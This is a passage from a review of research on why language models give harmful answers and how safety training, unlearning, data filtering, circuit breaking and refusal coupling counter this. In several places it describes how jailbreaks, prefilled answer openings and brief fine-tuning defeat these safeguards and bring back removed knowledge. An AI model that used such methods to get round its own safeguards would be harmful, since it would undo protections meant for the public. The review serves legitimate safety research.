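| Quality of explanations of harm, 1 to 5 | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

The pruned models lost nearly all their ability to give harmful answers on this test and kept most of their ability to identify and explain harm. Pruning did not separate these abilities completely, since Llama wrongly called almost a third of harmless requests harmful. The researchers also had to supply the first words of each reply to get these figures, because the pruned models otherwise refused at least 99% of requests to explain why something was harmful.

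Pruning the weights for refusal had the opposite effect, making the models give harmful answers readily and explain harm less well. After a heavier form of this pruning, the score for Qwen's explanations fell from 5.0 to 2.4. Qwen said, for example, that a request to pirate software was harmful because the word "pirate" was ambiguous. The sets of weights for producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm hardly overlapped, but removing one set could still disturb another ability.

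The ability to detect harmful requests was hard to remove. In Llama, pruning it also damaged trivia answers and general coherence. In Qwen, pruning for detection produced a model that replied "no" whenever it was asked whether a request was harmful, yet it still refused 81% of harmful requests. It may have lost only the ability to answer "yes" to that question. If so, a model's answer about whether a request is harmful can be wrong even when the recognition that drives refusal still works.

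Writing an answer is generally harder than judging one, so any damage to a network might affect production first. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, showed this with ordinary pruning, which developers use to make models cheaper to run. They removed half of the weights in Qwen3-8B and tested it on questions that the original model had answered correctly both with and without multiple-choice options. The pruned model now needed to see the options to answer 12% of these questions in English and 50% in Bengali. In those cases, the correct answer had usually become less likely but was still within reach, with its first token typically ranking third or fourth among all possible tokens.

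General damage of this kind cannot explain the results of Orgad and colleagues. Their pruned models still wrote good explanations and answered open trivia questions almost as well as before, and random pruning of the same size had no effect. But pruning may have made harmful answers less likely rather than impossible. With 16 examples of compliance in the prompt, the pruned Llama model scored 0.245 for harmfulness, slightly above the unpruned model's 0.218.

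### What the pruned models still knew

Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence about what the pruned models know. Orgad and colleagues trained them on 30 harmful requests with harmful answers, and the models largely went back to giving harmful answers. Thirty examples cannot contain the details needed to answer 150 different requests, so much of the knowledge in the restored answers must have stayed in the weights.

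The recovery was incomplete. For answers whose openings the researchers had also supplied, another language model rated usefulness to a malicious user from 1 to 10. The median for the unpruned models was 9, while the pruned models gave many more answers rated 4 or lower. For example, when asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama model listed the tool's features in detail, while the pruned one named the tool and restated the request in a sentence. StrongREJECT scored the two answers similarly, at 0.95 and 0.81.

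Pruning may have destroyed some details, or 30 examples may not have been enough to restore the model's ability to use them. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct or test the pruned models on a benchmark of dangerous facts such as WMDP. Several test categories, including hate speech and adult content, require few facts. The evidence that harmful knowledge survived is therefore good but indirect.

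Even so, the experiments show that a model can stop giving most of its harmful answers while keeping much of the knowledge behind them. This is evidence against the knowledge explanation, under which the answers would disappear only if the model lost the facts. The activation explanation does not fully account for the result either, because it concerns how recognizing harm leads to refusal. The pruned weights act later, when the model has failed to refuse and is composing the answer.

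Orgad and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole mechanism. The weights they pruned are necessary for most harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model with only those weights would produce nothing intelligible. Writing malware also requires grammar, programming and general reasoning, and the method deliberately spares the weights that support those abilities.

### Pruning before emergent misalignment

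The same method reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow bad task. Orgad and colleagues tested it on bad medical advice, dangerous advice on extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and had it answer another 1,000 prompts. They used those answers to choose which weights to prune from the original model, then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

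A reply counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the training. Pruning lowered the rate of such replies in every model and for every subject, and pruning weights chosen using one subject usually also lowered the rate for another. One Qwen model trained on extreme sports suggested making quick money by selling counterfeit goods and then vanishing, while its pruned counterpart suggested buying items cheaply and reselling them at auction.

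The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice as thoroughly as the unpruned ones, so pruning limited only how far the behaviour spread. The weights for answering harmful requests seem to be mostly different ones, because pruning those reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally and by less. Pruning sometimes damaged other abilities. Removing the weights chosen using the extreme sports data made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model considerably worse at programming.

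### Patching in activations from harmless prompts

Ganguli and Moraffah looked for the source of harmful answers in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used pairs of similar prompts, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and a request for one on making a book. For each pair, they measured each component's indirect effect, which is how far copying its activations from the harmless run into the harmful run moves the next-token prediction towards the harmless one.

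The effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last one. It came mainly from MLP blocks. On a scale with a maximum of 2, late MLP blocks reached about 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.15 in the aligned Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.05 in the aligned Llama-3.2-3B and 0.01 in its base version. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful answers result from failures in late MLP blocks, which signal to a small set of neurons in the last layer that act as a gate.

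This method can show what produces a harmful answer only if the model was going to give one. The study describes its harmful prompts as ones the model is meant to reject, and it did not select cases where the model had complied. *PatchBench* (2026), a set of tests for repairs made by activation patching, avoids this problem by starting from harmful answers the model has given.

If the model refuses a prompt, the patch would at best show what makes it refuse. Even that is doubtful here, because four of the six models were base models, which generally refuse less often than their aligned versions. In those models, much of the difference between the two predictions may come from the subject of the prompt. The study did not test whether late MLP blocks carry any difference in subject just as strongly, which it could have done by comparing two harmless prompts, such as one about a book and one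 about a cake.

Its one detailed example also shows little sign of a choice between refusing and complying. On the bomb prompt, the most likely next token in the aligned Qwen2.5-7B was "calor". Patching late layers changed it to "shelter", "shell" or a full stop with a line break. None of these tokens begins a refusal or a helpful answer, though Ganguli and Moraffah interpret the change as the model getting past its safeguards.

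The negative effect in the last layer is hard to interpret for another reason. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream after the last layer, the model must make the same prediction as on the harmless prompt. The indirect effect would then equal the whole original gap and could not be negative. So the patch must have replaced less than the whole stream, or the positions in the two prompts did not match. Either way, the negative values are poor evidence of a gate. No small group of neurons had a significant effect either, which suggests that the effect is spread over many neurons.

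When the researchers steered the three late layers with the largest effects towards harmless activations, the model's defence improved by only about 4%.

### Choosing to answer and writing the answer

Scoring the next token can reveal a model's choice to answer if researchers use prompts that it does answer. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) used jailbreak prompts to which Llama-2-7B-chat replied with openings such as "Sure, here is". They found that a circuit containing 5% of the connections between the model's components was responsible for these openings. When they removed the circuit for the first token and let the intact model write the rest, the model refused 80% of one set of prompts and 48% of another, compared with about 30% when they inserted a random first token.

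The intact model wrote everything after the first token, so the experiment changed whether the model answered but not its ability to write a harmful answer. When Mehrbod and colleagues removed the circuit for the whole reply, the model wrote nonsense. The circuit evidently includes parts the model needs to write any text, so it is not specific to harmful writing.

Studies that score whole replies place the choice to answer earlier in the network than Ganguli and Moraffah do. Chowdhury and colleagues tested role-play jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B, counting harmful answers and refusals separately. Just before the reply began, they replaced some components' outputs with those from a prompt that lacked part of the role-play. Replacing the outputs of a few attention heads cut the rate of harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points, and replacing the output of one MLP block cut it by 33.3 points. The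 influential components lay about a third to halfway through the network.

Orgad and colleagues found refusal in the same part of this model. They looked for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning refusal weights worked as well as pruning them throughout the network. Five layers out of 32 were enough in Llama, six of 48 in the smaller Qwen model and seven of 64 in the larger one.

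The weights for harmful answers were much more spread out than those for refusal. In Llama, the researchers had to prune them in 16 consecutive layers to match the full effect. Pruning the best run of eight layers only lowered the harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.61. In the Qwen models, even pruning half of the layers was not enough. The comparison with refusal is not exact, because the researchers used an older method there that removes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own.

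The pruning results suggest that harmful answers do not come from late layers alone. Pruning the second half of the network left the score at 0.67 in Llama, no better than no pruning at all, and at 0.63 and 0.62 in the Qwen models. Ganguli and Moraffah's results could differ because they studied smaller models, in which harmful answers may be less separable from other text. A simpler explanation that fits both studies is that late MLP blocks help turn earlier computation into a prediction of the next word, so harmful and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart there, while a complete harmful answer depends on weights throughout much of the network. Ganguli and Moraffah recommend focusing safety measures on the late MLP blocks, but the pruning results give little reason to expect that changing those blocks alone would stop harmful answers.

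## What happens when the harmful knowledge is removed

If the knowledge explanation is right, a model without the dangerous facts should be of little help to a malicious user even when it doesn't refuse. Pruning did not test this, because the pruned models kept much of what they knew. Researchers have tried to produce such a model in two ways. Unlearning alters a trained model to remove the facts, while filtering keeps the relevant text out of the pretraining data.

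### Unlearning and its reversal

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a model on two sets of text, one about the subject it should forget and one about other things. The simplest methods make the model worse at predicting the first set while keeping it good at predicting the second, by lowering

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the other abilities get. A widely used alternative, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), comes from the creators of the WMDP benchmark. On text about the unwanted subject, RMU pushes the activations at certain layers towards a random vector, and on other text it keeps them close to their original values.

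After unlearning, a low test score may mean that the facts are gone or only that the model no longer produces them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made the difference precise. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning had really removed that date, the final weights would be the same, apart from chance, in a world where the organisation dated from 1949. In symbols, if $\theta$ is the original weights, $U$ the unlearning method and $Y$ the answer, removal means

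$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They collected facts that give no clue to each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest, so any answers that came back must have been in the weights all along. The researchers scored each method by its recovery rate:

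$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

In Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and every set of facts learned in pretraining, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. Guessing accounts for some of this rate, but not most of it. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that had lost all the facts would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of only 36%. Stronger unlearning did not help much. In one test, RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on unrelated questions to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the unlearned facts.

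The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2% at best after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed the birthdays from the model. Many tests of unlearning use freshly taught facts, and this result suggests such tests make unlearning methods look better than they are.

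Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared two unlearning methods with ordinary refusal training by DPO on the same subjects. Their 7-billion-parameter model originally scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. The table shows its accuracy after each kind of training and after two ways of reversing it:

| | RMU | Negative preference optimisation | DPO refusal training |
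|---|---|---|---|
| After the training | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After brief fine-tuning on text outside the unlearned subject | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that RMU left the facts in the weights and disrupted the activations that retrieve them, because removing directions from the activations cannot teach a model hundreds of facts about biology. Yet when Łucki and colleagues converted the residual stream into an answer at each layer, the RMU model scored close to chance at every one. The WMDP Benchmark had also found RMU robust to probes. Knowledge can evidently remain in a model even when these methods fail to read it from the activations.

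Later work has not overturned this conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. In November 2026, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi) still described unlearning after training as often brittle. Unlearning can make facts harder to retrieve, but the methods tested so far do not reliably remove them, so they cannot cleanly test the knowledge explanation.

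### Models that never saw the text

O'Brien and colleagues provided a better test by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered text. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion contained more instructional and scientific material.

The filter has two stages. The first searches every document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on WMDP's biology topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data, as 91.58% of the web documents did. In the second stage, a small classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples classifies the remaining documents as ones to keep or remove. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

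The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the first stage flagged, which was 8.42% of the general documents and 9.36% of those in the final phase. A weaker version used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. The models trained on the remaining documents scored around chance on the cloze test of WMDP's biology questions and showed no apparent loss of general knowledge or common sense.

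The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. This had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. If filtering had only hidden the knowledge, the training should have brought some of it back, as it did in the circuit-broken models.

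In a harder test, they fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific text about the removed subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining did. One would expect a model to learn this slowly if the material were new to it.

Ten thousand steps is not much protection in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of that length takes about ten hours on a single high-end processor and costs around $50. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text may be harder, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make and cover only relatively harmless material.

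Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts it is given, such as the paper abstracts that let the filtered models answer well. Adding circuit breaking largely stopped the models from using such material. But no defence the researchers tried, alone or in combination, withstood fine-tuning together with facts in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false knowledge by adding papers rewritten to be full of errors to the final phase of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the field to exploit clues in the questions.

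### Filtering single tokens

When one paragraph of a page is dangerous, a document filter must either discard the whole page or keep all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the subject closest to it. They first labelled medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder's medical features, then used those labels to train a classifier that needs less compute. One version of the method let the model read medical tokens but never trained it to predict them. The other replaced them with a blank marker.

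The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much computing the filter had in effect wasted:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computing used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computing an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text}}.$$

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with blanked-out tokens. The model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. It scored near chance on two medical exams and got slightly worse at biology, with no detectable loss in other subjects.

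These models still answered everyday health questions, but their answers were mostly wrong or irrelevant. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Removing the facts therefore made the answers worse but didn't stop the models from trying to answer, as all three explanations predict. Such a failure would usually be safe for a weapons question, but it wouldn't protect against abuse or threats.

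### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters also remove harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the unwanted documents, only 44% of what it flags is unwanted. A less strict classifier would keep more of the harmless text but also more of the dangerous text.

Shilov and colleagues' alternative, selective gradient masking, leaves the unwanted text in the training data and controls which weights learn from it. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. Training then treats each document according to its label:

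| Label | What happens during training | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | The model uses all its weights, but updates to the ordinary ones are set to zero | Reserved only |
| Other subjects | The reserved weights are switched off | Ordinary only |
| Uncertain | Nothing special | All |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, which should remove the model's knowledge of the subject. The method can still work when some documents on the subject are unlabelled, because once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, those documents mainly change the same weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish. When they deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled, gradient masking removed the language more thoroughly than filtering did, though it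 also harmed the model's English somewhat more.

They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed biology. At any level of performance on other subjects, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text. It needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea with a shared core and four separate modules for different capabilities. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, confining a capability lets a developer make two models from one training run, one with the capability for trusted users and one without it.

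### How much retraining brings the knowledge back

Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of the training data and used it as negative examples. Every 50 steps, they interrupted pretraining for one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This simple method often damages a finished model when used for unlearning, but it did little general harm when used during pretraining.

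Three groups measured how many tokens of fine-tuning on the removed subject it took to match an unfiltered model's predictions. Their absolute figures differ enormously, so the table gives each method's figure as a multiple of the figure for RMU in the same study:

| Method | Shilov and colleagues (biology, 254 million parameters) | Rathi and Radford (medicine, 1.8 billion) | Glarou and Jaggi (medicine, 1 billion) |
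|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Document filtering | 6.5 to 7.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Token filtering | not tested | 3 to 13 | 1.5 |
| Gradient masking | 7.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Suppression during pretraining | not tested | not tested | 13.9 |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, which explains why document filtering alone scores below 1 in their column. That choice does not explain why blanking out tokens was almost nine times as durable as removing documents in Rathi and Radford's study but only about twice as durable in Glarou and Jaggi's. Gradient masking was no more durable than a strict document filter, so its advantage is that it preserves more neighbouring knowledge.

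In the billion-parameter models, just 100,000 tokens of medical papers were enough to undo document filtering by this measure, and 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the pretraining text, were enough to undo suppression. However, predicting medical papers partly involves learning their style and vocabulary, so a model may match an unfiltered one on this measure before it has relearned the facts.

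Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern outside language. They trained models to predict the building blocks of proteins, using data that excluded all viral proteins. The filter hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models and barely affected performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored performance for no more than about $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, which is encouraging, but filtering appears to protect best against people who cannot get the missing data.

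### Toxic text that makes models safer

These experiments removed factual knowledge. When researchers have filtered out toxic or generally harmful text instead, the results have been less favourable.

Li and colleagues, who added posts from the forum 4chan to clean web text, got the best results when the posts made up about 10% of the data. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' output on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

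| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. But weak steering of the model trained on 4chan data reduced toxicity more than strong steering of the clean model did, and it harmed text prediction much less. When strongly steered, the 4chan model was also slightly more resistant to an automated jailbreak, which succeeded in 38.5% of attacks, compared with 46% for the clean model. Without steering, over three quarters of the attacks succeeded on either model.

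Li and colleagues explain this by how models share space between concepts. They define the entanglement of a concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept,

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Removing one unit of toxicity then removes 0.8 units of informality too. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large. In a tiny transformer trained on artificial sequences, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. They did not measure entanglement directly in the language models, but probes did detect toxicity a little more accurately in a model that had seen 4chan text.

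Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that filtering alone could make refusals less durable. They scored web text for harmfulness and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. Every model then had the same safety training, after which almost none of them answered harmful requests. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and tested them again:

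| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| The same, plus riskier text rewritten to explain its dangers | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such things are harmful | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text cannot learn how to respond to it. But the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is modest, and keeping only the safest text also discards a good deal of harmless information, which may have contributed to the rise. Marking unsafe passages with a special token during pretraining had a larger effect. It lowered the rate to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the token only in fine-tuning. A model seems to benefit from learning early which text is harmful, as the recognition explanation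 predicts.

### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues offered a speculative way to reconcile these findings. In their account, knowledge of a laboratory procedure is precise and comes from a few documents, so removing those documents prevents a model from learning it. A propensity, such as being abusive or trying to comply with a harmful request, can emerge from almost any text. To control a propensity, a model may need to have seen examples of it.

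Removing knowledge need not make a model harder to train to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford think the model had learned to refuse questions containing words it had hardly seen in training. This would not work for toxicity, because toxic text is made of words that also appear in harmless text.

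Their explanation also implies that the model detected whether text was unfamiliar, not whether it was harmful. Probes on the filtered models separated medical from other text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse a whole field, but would struggle to make it refuse only the dangerous part. The result also depended on the method, since the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

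For propensities, O'Brien and colleagues tested the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. This agrees with the hypothesis, but it is not an independent test, because these models had helped to inspire the hypothesis. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), removing discussion of AI from the pretraining text made models less likely to choose misaligned behaviour, and adding text about AI systems behaving well had a much larger effect. Filtering can evidently weaken a propensity, which counts against a strict version of the hypothesis.

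Evidence from image models is mixed. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models trained on fewer unsafe images produced fewer of them, but even models trained only on images that the filter didn't identify as unsafe still produced some. Further training on exclusively safe images raised the unsafe rate in every model, and the gap in that rate between models trained with 0% and 10% unsafe images shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. These results are hard to attribute to either knowledge or its use, because producing an unsafe image requires both the ability to depict it and a tendency to do so.

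Methods other than filtering may remove propensities more successfully. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) presents a method that confines unwanted behaviour to a removable add-on during reinforcement learning, much as selective gradient masking confines knowledge during pretraining. Its experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. If the approach holds up, the difficulty of removing propensities comes from trying to do it by deleting documents rather than from the propensities themselves.

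None of these studies compares removing dangerous knowledge with removing toxic text under the same conditions. Most of the work on knowledge measured whether answers were correct or how well models predicted text, and O'Brien and colleagues' models had no instruction training. The work on toxicity measured what models wrote, usually after steering or safety training. Part of the apparent difference between knowledge and propensity may therefore come from how each was measured. A fairer experiment would remove dangerous facts from one model's pretraining data and toxic text from another's, give both the same safety training, and then test whether each answers correctly and whether it complies with harmful requests.

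## How the diagnosis bears on the design of safety training

The right safety training depends on which failure it has to fix. The table lists the remedies each diagnosis implies and also covers the case where the facts come from outside the model.

| What went wrong | Remedies that address it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model stores dangerous facts | Filter the pretraining text, or confine the facts to weights that developers can remove | The model still tries to help, and abuse or threats need no special facts |
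| The model does not register the harm | Safety examples in more languages, disguises and settings | Requests unlike any of the examples |
| The model registers the harm but does not refuse | Tie the harm signal to refusal, or have the model judge the request before it answers, as in *R1-ACT* | Requests whose harm never registers |
| The facts come from a document or search tool | Control what the tool returns, or disrupt the writing of harmful answers | People who can use the tool themselves |

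Most safety training scores only what the model writes, so it cannot aim at a single row of this table. Some newer methods also set targets for the activations.

### Circuit breaking

A model trained to refuse can still write harmful text once an attack gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore disrupted the activations from which a model writes a harmful answer, rather than changing how it refuses. If those activations no longer resemble the original ones, the answer should break down regardless of which attack prompted it.

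The training needs harmful text, on which the activations should change, and ordinary text, on which they should stay the same. For models that already refused well, the researchers removed the requests from the harmful examples, leaving only the answers, to bypass the refusal mechanism and trigger the activations involved in writing harmful text.

Let $h_0(x)$ be the original model's activations on text $x$ and $h(x)$ those of the model in training. The two losses are

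$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_{\text{harmful}}),\, h(x_{\text{harmful}}))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_0(x_{\text{ordinary}}) - h(x_{\text{ordinary}}) \rVert,$$

and at step $t$ of $T$ the training lowers

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. All the weight is on rerouting at the start, and by the end the two losses count equally. Suppose the original activation on a harmful passage is $(3, 4)$. A new activation of $(4, 3)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to it, so the rerouting loss is still high. At $(4, -3)$ the similarity is 0 and the loss is satisfied.

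Zou and colleagues originally reported that the rate of harmful answers, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. Llama's rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3% on attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues had used this kind of attack to show how shallow safety training is.

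Circuit breaking did worse in later tests. Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported that one attack from the original evaluation, which alters the numerical encoding of the input, succeeded every time after a few simple changes. Such an attack requires access to the model's internals, and Schwinn cautions that the result may not carry over to more realistic attacks. Retraining is the bigger worry for openly available models, since O'Brien and colleagues quickly undid circuit breaking by training on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

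Circuit breaking might be easy to undo because the rerouting loss allows a rotation that preserves all the information in the activation, such as the quarter turn from $(3, 4)$ to $(4, -3)$. The later layers can no longer use the rotated activation, but a little further training might adapt them to it or reverse the rotation. Nobody has shown that circuit breaking works by such a rotation. Zou and colleagues developed the method from RMU, the unlearning method that left facts recoverable from the weights.

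### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and then trains the model on them. Latent adversarial training, which *HARC* lists among the methods that act on activations, perturbs the model's internal state during training instead. In its general form the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(q,\,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon}\ -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid q,\ h + \delta)\Big].$$

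Here $q$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a safe reply, and $\delta$ is a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$ that the training procedure adds to the activations $h$. The inner step searches for the $\delta$ that makes the safe reply least likely. The outer step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the safe reply likely despite $\delta$.

Suppose a model refuses whenever $r \cdot h$ is above zero, where $r$ is a refusal direction of length 1, and that the product is 0.5 on some harmful request. The worst perturbation of length 1 points opposite to $r$ and lowers the product to −0.5, so the model answers. For the model to refuse under every perturbation of that length, training has to raise the product above 1. This can also raise the product on harmless requests, so the training needs a term that keeps the model answering those.

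Researchers using this method don't have to know which signal an attack weakens, because the inner search can lower the harm signal, the refusal signal or anything else the safe reply depends on. But many of the perturbations may not match any prompt that a person could write, which is the problem Grant and colleagues found with interventions in general. Training may then sacrifice some of the model's usefulness to guard against states it would never reach. A real attack may also move the activations by more than $\varepsilon$.

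### Coupling harm recognition to refusal

HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) is the remedy based most directly on the activation explanation. It starts from the observation that a persona attack lowers the refusal signal on the prompt, having another model rewrite the request lowers the harm signal, and disguising it as code lowers both.

*HARC* also examines activations while the model is writing. It averages the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of many replies and computes two more directions, one separating harmful answers from harmless ones and the other separating refusals from harmful answers. During successful persona and rewriting attacks, both signals returned strongly as the model wrote. Under the code disguise they were weaker, but still distinguishable from those on harmless text. *HARC* concludes that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it, but too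 late to change its response.

"Recognises" may be too strong, because a direction that separates harmful answers from harmless ones could reflect their subject matter rather than their harmfulness, as Wu and colleagues' harm direction could. The researchers also measured each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a signal easier to find.

HARC's training then raises both signals together. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the same for the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. For harmful and harmless requests the losses are

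$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\ p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $m$ is the level that both signals should reach. Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and a harmful request gives $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$. The harm term is then zero, and the refusal term contributes a loss of 0.4. A matching pair of losses applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply. The full objective is

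$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{reply}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}},$$

in which $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ penalises any change in the model's predictions on harmless conversations and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ trains it to write refusals to harmful requests. The researchers apply the coupling losses to between two and four layers, chosen where harm and refusal are most separate, and recompute the directions every 200 steps because training shifts them.

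The coupling losses do not require refusal to depend on harmfulness. They add a harmfulness term to a refusal term, so the pressure to raise one signal is the same regardless of the other's level, and a model could satisfy both terms by learning two unrelated responses to the same requests. The trained models show some sign of a link, because the harmfulness and refusal directions became more similar in the trained layers and stayed more similar in later layers. Where the directions overlap, raising one signal also partly raises the other.

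### What coupling does to safety and usefulness

The researchers compared their method with others on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak, the share of harmless but alarming questions from XSTest that the models refused, and an average score on five tests of general ability. In each cell the first figure is for Llama and the second for Qwen:

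| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless questions refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.0%, 63.2% | 10.9%, 9.1% | 66.8, 71.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on refusals | 15.7%, 25.7% | 23.9%, 33.9% | 64.7, 63.0 |
| DPO | 6.7%, 32.4% | 48.8%, 16.5% | 64.5, 70.3 |
| Circuit breaking | 12.0%, 50.9% | 11.3%, 5.7% | 66.6, 70.1 |
| RepBend, which bends activations along learned safety directions | 7.8%, 1.9% | 87.8%, 100% | 55.1, 46.2 |
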